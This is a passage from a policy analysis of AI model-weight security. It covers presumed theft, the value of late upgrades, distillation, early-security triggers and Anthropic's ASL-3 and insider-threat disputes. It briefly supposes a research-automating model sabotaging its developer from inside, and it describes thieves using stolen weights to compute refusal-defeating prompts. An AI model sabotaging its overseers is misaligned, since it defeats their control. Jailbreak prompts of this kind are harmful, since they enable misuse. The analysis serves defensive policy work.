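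The rule gives sensible results in the first four cases. The example developer has to rebut the presumption and may fail, because its logs don't cover the spring. If it had established the danger on 1 May, its 90 days of logs would have covered the whole 89-day window, and it would have had a good chance of succeeding. If it had kept two copies instead of 40, with complete logs, the presumption would not have applied.

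The last case shows a flaw in the rule. A model that requires SL5 is one that the most capable states might try to steal, and 20 days could be plenty of time for them. Their thefts are also the least likely to show up in logs, so complete logs should count for less. The rule needs an exception that applies the presumption to any model requiring SL4 or SL5, whatever its points. For these models, the government should decide whether the developer has rebutted the presumption, after asking its intelligence agencies what they know. Since no frontier company is known to have reached SL4, even the most careful developers of such models would face the presumption, which is tolerable only because it carries no penalty.

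The points also treat 20 extra copies as equal to five extra months, which nobody has the data to support, and they score a developer at 180 days differently from one at 181, though the first is hardly safer. A regulator should be able to move a case up or down one band if it gives written reasons. The regulator should also count the copies that existed during the window, so that a developer cannot improve its score by deleting them in September.

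The presumption should end once anyone can download a model with the same dangerous ability, because a stolen copy then adds little to the danger. If open-weight models stay less than a year behind the best closed ones, that would usually happen within a year of the model's release. But the general lag is a poor guide to any particular ability, since the makers of open-weight models may deliberately leave out hazardous biological data. The regulator would have to test open-weight models for that ability before ending the presumption.

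## What is a later upgrade worth if the weights may already be gone?

If the law presumes that the weights may have leaked, the developer can reasonably ask why it should still pay to guard them. In the example, hardening costs $60 million and does nothing about a copy made in March.

### The case against upgrading

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, and nobody can take it back. The example developer held the weights at SL2 for 212 days, with 40 copies on its systems and no surviving logs for the first 122 days. An intelligence service that wanted the model had all that time to take it and would probably have left no trace. On this view, the October upgrade is poor value because it stops only thieves who are slower or less skilled than those who may already have succeeded.

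The upgrade may also do harm by giving false reassurance. Once the developer announces that it has reached SL3, its directors may stop asking whether the weights leaked in the spring, and officials who were checking drug stocks may turn to other work. The developer's best security engineers also spend three months protecting a file that a foreign laboratory may already have, when they could be preparing secure storage for the next model.

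Much of this is true. The upgrade does nothing about an existing copy, and people may well overrate it. But the argument assumes that a possible theft is certain and that a second thief would add nothing to the harm.

### The value formula

Let *p* be the probability that someone already has a copy. Let *H*₀ be the chance of a theft over the coming year if the developer changes nothing, *H*₁ the chance after the upgrade, and *L* the harm that a theft would cause. If one leak does all the damage, the upgrade is worth

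(1 − *p*) × (*H*₀ − *H*₁) × *L*

The factor 1 − *p* is there because the upgrade helps only if nobody has the weights yet.

Suppose that *H*₀ is 23 per cent and *H*₁ is 6 per cent. These figures are higher than the 4 and 1 per cent in the cost-benefit example for hardening because they allow for thieves learning of the danger. A 5 per cent chance of theft over the 212-day exposure window equals about 8.5 per cent over a year. If the discovery triples the daily risk, the yearly figure rises to 23 per cent.

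The upgrade removes about 16 percentage points of risk if *p* is 5 per cent, and about 3 if *p* is 80 per cent. The sceptic is right that the value falls steeply, but a 3-point reduction can still be worth buying. At 80 per cent, spending $60 million makes sense if a theft would cause more than about $1.8 billion of harm. At 5 per cent, the threshold is about $370 million. With the milder figures of 4 and 1 per cent, the threshold at 80 per cent would be $10 billion, so the chance that the weights have already been stolen is only one of several factors that determine whether the upgrade is worth buying.

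A high *p* is also hard to reconcile with a low *H*₀. If the chance of a theft in spring was 80 per cent because SL2 was easy to beat, the same weakness would make a theft over the next year about 94 per cent likely. An upgrade that cut this to 6 per cent would reduce the overall chance of a leak by 17.5 percentage points, slightly more than in the first case, even though there would be only a 20 per cent chance that the weights were still secret. This somewhat overstates the upgrade's value, because SL3 might not stop thieves who had found SL2 so easy. But the upgrade loses most of its value only if *p* is high for a reason that no longer applies, such as a record of a 2-terabyte transfer by a route that the developer has since closed.

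The same figures show how misleading an announcement of SL3 could be. With *p* at 5 per cent, the chance that someone has a copy a year after the upgrade is about 10.7 per cent, and 5 of those points come from the spring, before the upgrade. Nearly half of the remaining risk therefore cannot be reduced by better storage. A regulator can deal with this by requiring the developer to state the dates of the weak storage whenever it announces the upgrade, and by continuing to prepare for a leak. Leaving the weights in weak storage would avoid the false assurance but would increase the danger.

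### When a second thief adds harm

The formula assumes that all the harm comes from the first leak. To drop that assumption, let *M* be the extra harm that a new thief would cause when someone else already has a copy. The upgrade is then worth

(*H*₀ − *H*₁) × [(1 − *p*) × *L* + *p* × *M*]

If *M* is zero, this is the original formula. If *M* equals *L*, the upgrade is worth 17 per cent of *L* whether or not a thief already has the weights. The table gives the upgrade's value as a percentage of *L*.

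| Chance that someone already has a copy | *M* is zero | *M* is 30% of *L* | *M* equals *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (before any audit) | 16 | 16 | 17 |
| 24% (after an unexplained finding in the logs) | 13 | 14 | 17 |
| 80% | 3 | 7 | 17 |
| 100% (the developer has proof of a theft) | 0 | 5 | 17 |

*M* depends on the kind of danger. For biological weapons, *M* is above zero even though a single holder could cause a catastrophe, because most holders would never try. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of causing an outbreak, one holder would mean a 2 per cent risk and ten holders about 18 per cent, so each new thief would add nearly as much risk as the first. *M* could even exceed the expected harm from the first theft if an intelligence service stole the first copy and a terrorist group stole a later one. The intelligence service would have good reasons not to start a pandemic that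 could reach its own country, and the terrorist group might not care about that risk.

For hacking, *M* is probably a large fraction of *L*. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations, and these groups have different victims. A second group with the model would attack hospitals or banks that the first had ignored. It would do less damage where it relied on the same software flaws as the first group, because defenders fix many of those flaws after the first attacks.

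If the danger is that the model can automate AI research, the value of a later security upgrade depends largely on who stole the weights first. A theft by the developer's main foreign rival may do most of the strategic damage at once, but nearly all of that damage is still avoidable if the thief was a criminal gang without a data centre.

### The leaks of LLaMA and a Mistral model

*M* falls to about zero once the weights are on the internet, as they were in both known leaks. Meta announced its LLaMA models on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted them on the message board 4chan as a torrent. Torrent users download pieces of a file from each other, so there is no central server to shut down. Meta asked websites to remove copies, without much effect. Within days, hobbyists were running a small version on laptops. In July,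 Meta published the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a leaked Mistral model with 70 billion parameters to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Mistral made no serious effort to have it removed.

Better storage after either leak would not have protected the weights that had already leaked. But neither model was dangerous by present standards, so the lack of visible catastrophe afterwards doesn't show what would happen if a more capable model leaked.

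The LLaMA case is also a reason to keep the number of holders small. Many researchers had the weights during that week, and it took only one person to publish them. A private theft can also become a public leak if the thief sells the file, loses it to another thief or has a careless employee. An intelligence service would try to keep its copy to itself, so whether anyone else got the weights would still depend largely on the developer's security.

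### Who would come for the model now

Thieves who learn of the discovery know which file to steal, so *H*₀ depends on how much the developer reveals. Anthropic and OpenAI took this into account when they handled a dangerous finding in December 2026. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), researchers testing unreleased models at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and tightened security around their most capable models. They did not suggest that anyone had stolen a model or that their earlier security had been inadequate, but both evidently thought it worth adding protection after the dangerous ability existed.

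Some thieves could not easily run the model they stole. The example model fills 2 terabytes, and Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Holding the weights would take 25 of these chips, and a working system would need perhaps 32. At an illustrative rent of $3 per chip an hour, 32 chips would cost about $2,300 a day.

This is a serious obstacle for a lone hobbyist but a trivial one for a criminal syndicate. Someone who wants help with a single pathogen may need the model for only a few weeks, while a state that wanted it to do the work of thousands of AI researchers would need a large data centre. A shortage of chips therefore lowers *L* much more for automated research than for biological weapons. It doesn't lower the chance of theft much, because a thief who cannot run the model can sell it to someone who can.

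### Later versions and training methods

The sceptic's argument applies to only one file, and the developer will go on making others. A successor finished in October cannot have been copied in March, so *p* starts at zero for that model and the upgrade has its full value. The same is true of any improved version that the developer makes by training the old model further. The exception is when an intruder is still inside the network, which is a reason to search for one before moving anything valuable into the new system.

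Training methods are also worth protecting, and a thief who has the March weights may still lack them. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's work on weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They report that between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a rival that was two years behind and stole all the missing methods would need only an eighth as much computing power to reach the same level. It could use the computing power it saved to build models more dangerous than the one it stole.

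A thief can learn some of these methods from stolen weights, but others can't be recovered from the file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways insights can leak, and the experts they consulted rated spying through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker. A few lines of code, a conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal an insight.

An egress limit cannot stop a leak that small. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartments, so that few employees or machines hold a complete method. They treat protection of the weights as the foundation for further measures, and accept that a company might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and a lower level for its methods. The upgrade in the example therefore provides part of the protection the developer needs for its methods, but even after the whole programme is finished, an employee could still reveal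 in conversation how to build the next model.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also acquire some of a model's abilities through distillation, which requires only the model's answers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

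According to the agencies, the companies got around regional restrictions through grey-market resellers, spread their requests over many routes and switched automatically to another when a developer blocked one. They sought the models' intermediate reasoning as well as their final answers. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3.

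The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release it until the end of September 2025. This discrepancy is a reason for some caution about the details, though it doesn't refute the general charge.

Distillation lowers the value of the upgrade because it gives rivals another route to the same ability. If there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will distil the dangerous ability before a theft could matter, the 16 points in the main example fall to about 11. The right percentage depends on the ability. A developer's classifiers can block answers about pathogens, so a rival would have little dangerous material to train on, whereas a thief with the weights could ask the model anything. The abilities that the agencies say DeepSeek and Moonshot copied were mostly commercial, such as legal work, writing, mathematics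 and software engineering. Of these, software engineering is the closest to a dangerous ability, because skill at writing code also helps people find and exploit its flaws.

A distilled model is also usually an imperfect copy. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). He limited this claim to selected benchmarks and warned that distillers can leave out the original's security measures (ASIS, *Distillation AI Systems*).

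Taking the example model offline in September would stop distillation as well as theft, but distillation could resume when the model returned to service on 30 November. To prevent that, NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers take measures unrelated to how the weights are stored: watching for unusual accounts and patterns of use, subtly altering answers to suspected distillers, and sharing what they learn with cloud companies and each other.

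### When protection becomes pointless

Guarding a model makes little sense once anyone can download one that is just as dangerous. The Code of Practice, published by the European Commission, accordingly exempts a model from its security commitment if the model's capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" with publicly downloadable weights. A suspected private theft does not end the duty to protect a model, so the sceptic's argument in effect fails under the Code. A leak like LLaMA's arguably would end the duty, because it makes the weights publicly downloadable.

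How soon the exemption would apply depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The gap has become short, but estimates differ. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average gap of about four months on a general index from the research group Epoch AI. The report's own calculation, from data on the length of tasks models can complete, gives 4.4 months.

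The gap is wider for hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber ability, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported the same gap on 23 October.

Suppose that the example model was at the frontier when the developer finished it on 1 February, and that these gaps applied to it.

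| Measure | Gap | When open models would catch up with the example model |
|---|---|---|
| General scores (Raschka) | 93 days | 5 May |
| Epoch's general index (Mozilla) | About 4 months | Early June |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | 4.4 months | Mid-June |
| Cyber ability (Barry) | 6 to 7 months | August to 1 September |

On every measure, open models would have caught up by the day the developer established the danger. The developer could then argue that it had no duty under the Code to protect the weights. If the open models have the same dangerous ability, that is the right result, and the discovery is a warning about them. The developer should therefore repeat its September tests on the best open-weight model, with the same prompts, tools and extra training. If that model proves equally dangerous, the $60 million would do more good if spent on vaccines or software repairs than on secure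 storage for the weights.

But an open-weight model can be better overall and still perform poorly on questions about pathogens, if its makers left that material out of its training data. The Code's exemption does not specify which capabilities to compare. If the comparison uses an overall score, the exemption could release a developer from guarding the only model that can help a novice make a weapon. If the closed model has to be worse at everything, the exemption will rarely apply.

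One of the Code's recitals supports a better reading, since it tells signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk. On that reading, the developer would compare the models on each danger separately and have to keep protecting the weights if its model was ahead on any of them. It would also have to consider what else a thief could learn from the weights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say can reveal training methods.

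The exemption never needs to be reversed, which is a clear advantage. Nobody can recall a published model, so once its release makes protecting the closed model pointless, that protection stays pointless. Better prompts or tools may later make the closed model more dangerous, but people can usually apply them to the open one too.

How quickly the developer must act also depends on how soon open models catch up. If they gain the dangerous ability four months after the discovery, only thefts during those four months matter. With *p* at 5 per cent, isolating the weights at once cuts the risk to the *H*₁ rate and removes about 6 points, compared with 16 over a full year. If open models need seven months, it removes about 10. If the developer instead leaves the weights in ordinary storage for the three months that hardening takes, and open models catch up a month later, the upgrade removes only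 about 1.5 points. A slow upgrade can therefore be nearly worthless even if nobody stole the weights in the spring.

If the American agencies are right, open models also catch up partly because of distillation. Kimi and GLM, the open models with the shortest gaps in these comparisons, come from Moonshot and Z.ai, two of the six companies in the advisory. A developer that limits distillation may therefore keep its lead longer, and its weights would stay worth guarding for longer.

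### Encrypted messages recorded for later

Governments face a similar problem with encrypted messages. Someone who cannot read a message today can record it and wait for a way to break the encryption. In *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai (2026) quotes the US National Security Agency (NSA) as saying that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose. The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

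The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found made the move to quantum-resistant encryption more urgent. The companies say that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and do not affect the American post-quantum standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials see no immediate threat but researchers expect the attacks to improve. The two companies had planned to make their own move over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier.

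Their move to new encryption will not protect anything an eavesdropper recorded in 2025. Those messages were already weak when people sent them, although nobody knew it, just as the example model was already dangerous in March. Still, hardly anyone thinks the new encryption is pointless, because it protects every message sent after the change.

The comparison suits a developer's future models better than its existing one. A spy who has recorded half of an embassy's messages still wants the rest, because they contain new secrets. An existing model's weights don't change, so a thief who copied all of them in March has no reason to come back. The case for guarding that model therefore depends on the chance that nobody has stolen it yet and on the harm that further thieves would add.

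Recorded traffic can also contain the weights. Suppose that the developer sent them between data centres in April, and that an intelligence service recorded the encrypted transfer without being able to read it. If someone later breaks the encryption method, the service will obtain the model, even if the original has been on an offline drive for years. Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the methods affected. Tsai also quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who advises people to assume that the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common families of encryption. A developer estimating *p* should therefore list every transfer of the weights over outside networks and how it was encrypted. It can use post-quantum encryption for future transfers.

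### Reducing the harm after a theft

If the developer learns that someone has its weights, it should first find out how they were taken. A thief who used a stolen login or a flaw in the network can come back for the successor model, and may still be inside the network.

The developer should also consider withdrawing the stolen version from sale. A person with the weights can calculate which odd-looking prompts will defeat the model's refusals, which is much harder to do through a website. The thief could then sell those prompts to people who have neither the weights nor the chips to run them, and the buyers could use the prompts on the developer's own service. A replacement with different weights and retrained refusals would make many of the prompts useless, though some usually work across related models.

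Cloud companies can make a stolen model harder to run by checking who rents large groups of AI chips and looking for customers who upload a terabyte or two and then start serving a model of unknown origin. These checks don't affect a state with its own data centres. They are most useful against criminals, who would otherwise rent chips with stolen credit cards.

Defenders probably gain most from a head start. The thief has to set up the hardware, remove the refusals and learn what the model can do, while the developer already has it running and knows how to use it well. If the model is good at hacking, the developer can widen its precautionary search for software flaws by giving trusted maintainers access. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release for a similar reason, because finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act". Defending against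 biological dangers is slower, because companies need months or years to develop and make a vaccine.

A thief may offer to delete the weights for a ransom, but the developer would have no way of checking that the thief had done so. In December 2024, hackers stole the records of millions of students from PowerSchool, an American software company. PowerSchool paid them and received a video that supposedly showed the data being deleted. In May 2025, someone used the same data to demand money from individual school districts.

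If the thief is a state, the developer can do little alone, but the developer's government can try to stop the copy from spreading. It can privately tell the thief's government that it knows about the theft and will hold that government responsible if the model reaches anyone else. This threat is credible only if investigators could recognise the model in use, for example by its watermark. It would not stop the state from using the model itself, but it would give the state a reason to guard the weights closely.

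## Would it be better to require strong security before the danger is known?

A developer that improves its security in September cannot change how it stored the weights in March. A law could avoid this problem by basing the required security level on what a model might be able to do, before anyone knows what it can do. If the example developer had kept its model under SL3 from 1 February, the weights would already have had the required protection when the testers established the danger on 1 September.

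The drawback is that some developers would pay to guard harmless models. How many would do so depends on what triggers the requirement.

### Three possible triggers

The law could trigger early security requirements based on the computing power used in training, a forecast of the model's abilities, or tests of checkpoints saved during training. Nobody has measured how often each trigger would go wrong, so the ratings in the table are judgements.

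| Trigger | How often too late | How often needlessly strict |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Rarely for the largest models, more often for small or specialised ones | Often |
| Forecast of abilities | Sometimes, mainly when progress speeds up | Sometimes |
| Tests of checkpoints | Usually, but often only by weeks | Rarely |

Training compute is the easiest criterion to check. A developer plans a large training run months ahead and knows roughly how many operations it will take. A regulator can compare that figure with the number of chips and the length of the run. The European threshold of 10^25 operations would cover the example model before its first checkpoint. But Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that threshold by June 2025, and few if any were known to need SL3.

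A fixed threshold also becomes less reliable over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months. If that pace continues, in about 27 months a developer could use 10^25 operations to match a model that takes 10^26 today.

A forecast can take such progress into account. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has drafted a template for companies' safety policies, though it does not present the template as its own recommendation. One version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) requires SL3 before a company develops a model that succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. The company cannot test a model before it exists, so it has to predict when it will develop one with this ability.

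Small errors in the prediction matter. Suppose that a company's current model can handle two-hour challenges, that this length doubles every four months, and that SL3 takes three months to build. The company expects its model to reach the dangerous level, eight hours, in month 8, so it starts work in month 5. If each doubling takes only three months, the dangerous model arrives in month 6 and spends two months without SL3. If each doubling takes six months, the security is ready four months early. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) asked testers to forecast how much further training and better prompting would improve their results, but called these forecasts informal and the methods an open research question. A company that dislikes the cost of security also has a reason to forecast slow progress.

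Checkpoint tests rely on evidence from the model itself, but each checkpoint is already on a disk when the testers examine it. METR suggests light tests at every doubling of effective compute and after each later phase of training. In a steady 100-day run, the last doubling takes 50 days, so a model that became dangerous on day 55 would go untested until day 100. If the developer waited for a fourfold increase, the gap between tests could reach 75 days. Near the end of a run, it would be better to test at fixed intervals of a week or two.

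A developer can also act on a result that falls well short of the danger. Anthropic's earlier policy called for a sixfold safety margin. In the same 100-day run, a model that would become dangerous on the last day would come within that margin around day 17. But when Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it could not predict such margins with confidence, and that some of its tests had left out basic methods for bringing out a model's full abilities. It dropped the fixed margin, and version 2.2 of the policy used an easier ability as a warning instead. Anthropic aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. For automated research, the policy did not strictly require that security until a model could replace a junior researcher.

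### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

The best-documented case of early security is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under the ASL-3 standard, before the company had established that the model needed it. Anthropic said it wanted to be able to apply the protections before a model might require them, and to start improving them early because it expected that to take several rounds.

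The decision began with Anthropic's forecast that future models would soon approach or cross the threshold for biological and similar weapons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, was far enough below that threshold to stay under ASL-2, but it had improved on some test tasks related to making biological weapons. Tests of Opus 4 supported the forecast. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of these tasks, and some outside testers reported that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried before.

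Anthropic did not apply the standard to Claude Sonnet 4, which it released on the same day. That model had improved less and stayed under ASL-2. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic still listed Sonnet 4 as its most capable model with only those protections, and described its knowledge of biology and chemistry as noticeably weaker than the newer Opus 4.6's. A rule based on training compute would probably have covered both of the May 2025 models.

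Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold after all. A law could copy this arrangement by requiring developers to start at the higher security level and provide evidence before moving to a lower one. If developers instead have to raise security only after someone finds evidence of danger, the weights stay exposed until then.

The decision set how Anthropic would guard Opus 4 from its release, but left open how well it had guarded the weights before then. The finished model must have existed for some time while testers examined it, and training would have left checkpoints. Version 2.2 covered storage as well as release, so stored copies needed ASL-3 security or an equivalent interim measure once Anthropic could no longer show that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold. Anthropic does not appear to have published when it reached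 that point or which controls protected earlier copies. Some controls were probably in place, since Anthropic described many of its planned ASL-3 security measures as already working in October 2024, and its May report mentions the "continued use" of two-party approval.

### Did Anthropic meet its own standard?

Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered theft by "sophisticated insiders", people with access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. Besides its argument about jailbreaks, it argued that the main danger from a model able to automate junior research is that the model could sabotage the company from inside, which it could do without being stolen.

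That second argument is weak, because a rival with a stolen copy of such a model could use it to speed up its own research, perhaps with poorer safeguards. The exclusion may also matter for outside attacks, since hackers often get in by taking over an insider's account. Two-party approval helps against that, but outsiders cannot tell how many employees the exclusion covers. The timing also raised the question of whether Anthropic could have met the older standard. It may have, perhaps with temporary measures, but no public evidence settles the matter.

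A second dispute concerned the cloud companies that run Claude. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka argued on LessWrong, the online forum he runs, that Anthropic was probably violating its policy. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied. Habryka pointed out that the policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and that Anthropic's weights were in many ordinary Amazon and Google data centres and would soon be in Microsoft's. If a senior executive at one of these companies approved a theft, that company's staff could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines and alter the access records. He thought a competent team could then read the weights from a machine's memory. As evidence he cited Anthropic's paper on securing such machines, which recommends measures that most data centres lack.

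Habryka did not think such a theft likely. He put the chance at about 6 per cent that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He did not find Anthropic's choice especially reckless, but he objected that the written policy promised something the company was not doing.

Clinton answered that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions, but that he could not discuss particular partnerships. By Habryka's account, he later added that the change of 14 May dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, also said the threat was outside the policy's scope. He doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, and said his main concern at this level of ability was individual terrorists or small groups.

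Much of the disagreement was about the word "insider", which the policy did not fully define. Habryka took it to mean Anthropic's own staff, perhaps 50 to 100 of whom would count as sophisticated insiders. He estimated that a definition covering everyone with access to the machines would include 2,000 to 3,000 people, many of them at other companies. Karnofsky replied that he had meant people with authorised access to the weights, and that even after asking colleagues he was not sure why the policy was worded differently. Habryka's objection applies again under this narrower reading, because most data-centre staff lack that authorisation and so would not fall under the exclusion. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic was well protected against those staff, though he said he did not know all the details.

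Another participant defended the cloud companies. Amazon's Nitro system gives Amazon staff no administrative access to customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in that claim. This is good evidence that an ordinary administrator could not look at the weights, but weaker evidence that a team able to take the hardware apart could not, since commercial chip makers do not generally design against physical attacks. Habryka's scenario therefore seems technically possible, but it also seems unlikely because executives would have to risk prison and their companies' cloud business. Whether the scenario put Anthropic in breach depends on a definition that Anthropic wrote and could change.

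### When the developer judges itself

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had reached a threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. Anthropic also planned a yearly outside review, but it would check only whether the company had followed its procedures. A law that accepted such findings would let the developer choose the standard, interpret it and declare that it had complied.

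Even an honest developer can be wrong about its own protections. Anthropic introduced its filters against biological misuse with Opus 4 in May 2025. The Next Web reports that the filters did not run on platforms used by Anthropic's contractors until April 2026, after 133 million chats had gone through without them. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had listed such filters among its protections and rated the risk from known biological and chemical weapons as very low but not negligible. This failure did not involve stolen weights, but a gap in weight security could go unnoticed in the same way.

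Outside reviewers can also reach different conclusions from the same evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's argument in its Risk Report that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR, which had access to some unpublished material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. This does not mean that METR thought the risk was high.

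A law should therefore itself define the attackers that developers must defend against, and specify whether they include the staff of cloud companies. It should also stop a developer from lowering the standard for a model it has already trained unless the regulator agrees. Clinton's refusal to discuss partnerships was reasonable in a public forum, but an outside assessor bound to secrecy could read the contracts and inspect the machines. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes a similar recommendation, that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate.

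### What early security costs

Strong security slows research because people who study or improve a model often need to work directly with its weights. If 200 researchers each lose 20 minutes a day waiting for approvals, the company loses the work of about eight full-time researchers, including some who work on safety. Anthropic reported that its stricter checks on code did not significantly slow its engineers, partly because Claude helped with the reviews. Higher security levels would slow research more, since they may require networks isolated from the internet. Anthropic (2026) reported in October that it had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security practices. The prototype may eventually show how much those practices slow research.

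Smaller developers would find early security harder to afford. If they employed the same share of security staff as Anthropic, 5.2 per cent, a company of 1,000 people would have 52, but a company of 40 would have two, who could hardly run more than 100 controls. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. But exempting them completely would be risky, because a dangerous model is equally useful to a thief whatever the size of its developer. A small developer could instead rent storage and computing power from a provider that already meets SL3.

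In the running example, a late upgrade costs $60 million, of which about $42 million is income lost while the model is offline and the other $18 million pays for building SL3. Suppose that running SL3 from February to September costs another $12 million, mostly in slower research. If the model proves dangerous, early security saves the $42 million in lost income but adds the $12 million, a net saving of $30 million before counting any thefts it prevents. If the model proves harmless, the developer wastes the $30 million cost of building and running SL3, or less if it can use the same system for its next model.

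Let *W* be the amount wasted on a harmless model, *S* the saving on a dangerous one, *r* the reduction in the chance of theft and *L* the harm a theft would cause. Early security is worth requiring if the share of covered models that prove dangerous is above

*W* / (*W* + *S* + *rL*)

If SL3 cuts the rate of theft to a quarter, as in the earlier hardening figures, the chance of a theft over the 212 days falls from 5 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, so *r* is 3.7 percentage points. Early security then pays if more than 22 per cent of the covered models prove dangerous, assuming a theft would cause $2 billion of harm, or more than 7 per cent if it would cause $10 billion. With a broad compute threshold, perhaps only one covered model in 20 would prove dangerous, and a theft would have to cause about $15 billion of harm for early security to pay.

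A developer that ignored harm to others would choose early security only if it expected more than half of its models to prove dangerous. This is the main argument for making early security compulsory.

Early security also gives developers less reason to delay tests, because a developer already at SL3 may not have to change how it stores or sells the model after a bad result. But the developer could then become complacent, stop testing and miss an ability that requires SL4.

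### The example with SL3 from the first day

The table compares the original example, in which isolation happens on 8 September, to two versions in which the developer uses SL3 from 1 February. All figures are illustrative.

| | SL2 at first, SL3 required | SL3 from the start, SL3 required | SL3 from the start, SL4 required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days in storage below the required level | 219 | 0 | 219 |
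| Chance of theft before 1 September | 5% | 1.3% | At least 1.3% |
| Search of old logs for a theft | Needed | Needed only if something looks suspicious | Needed |
| Time offline | 83 days | None | Until an SL4 facility exists |
| Lost income | $42 million | None | $500,000 a day |

In the middle column, the discovery on 1 September hardly disrupts the developer, which has had the required protection throughout. Some risk remains because SL3 can fail. The developer is in this position only if SL3 also covered the late checkpoints from January, so the requirement has to start with the training run.

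In the last column, the developer took precautions and still has to upgrade late. A law could not prevent this by requiring SL4 from the start, because no frontier developer is known to have reached SL4, so the requirement would amount to a ban on training. Until the upgrade, SL3 would still have kept out many less capable thieves.

Such surprises will probably continue, because developers find it increasingly hard to tell whether their models have reached risk thresholds. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it reported that thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, because models passed the available tests while the evidence of high risk remained weak. It also wrote that month that ruling out a model's ability to automate junior research increasingly required subjective judgements. Axios reported that OpenAI had the same difficulty with Astra in August.

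A law requiring strong security early would also come too late for models that developers have already trained. If it took effect on 1 October 2026, it could require SL3 for every new training run from that day, but any older model held at SL2 would already have an exposure window if it later proved dangerous.
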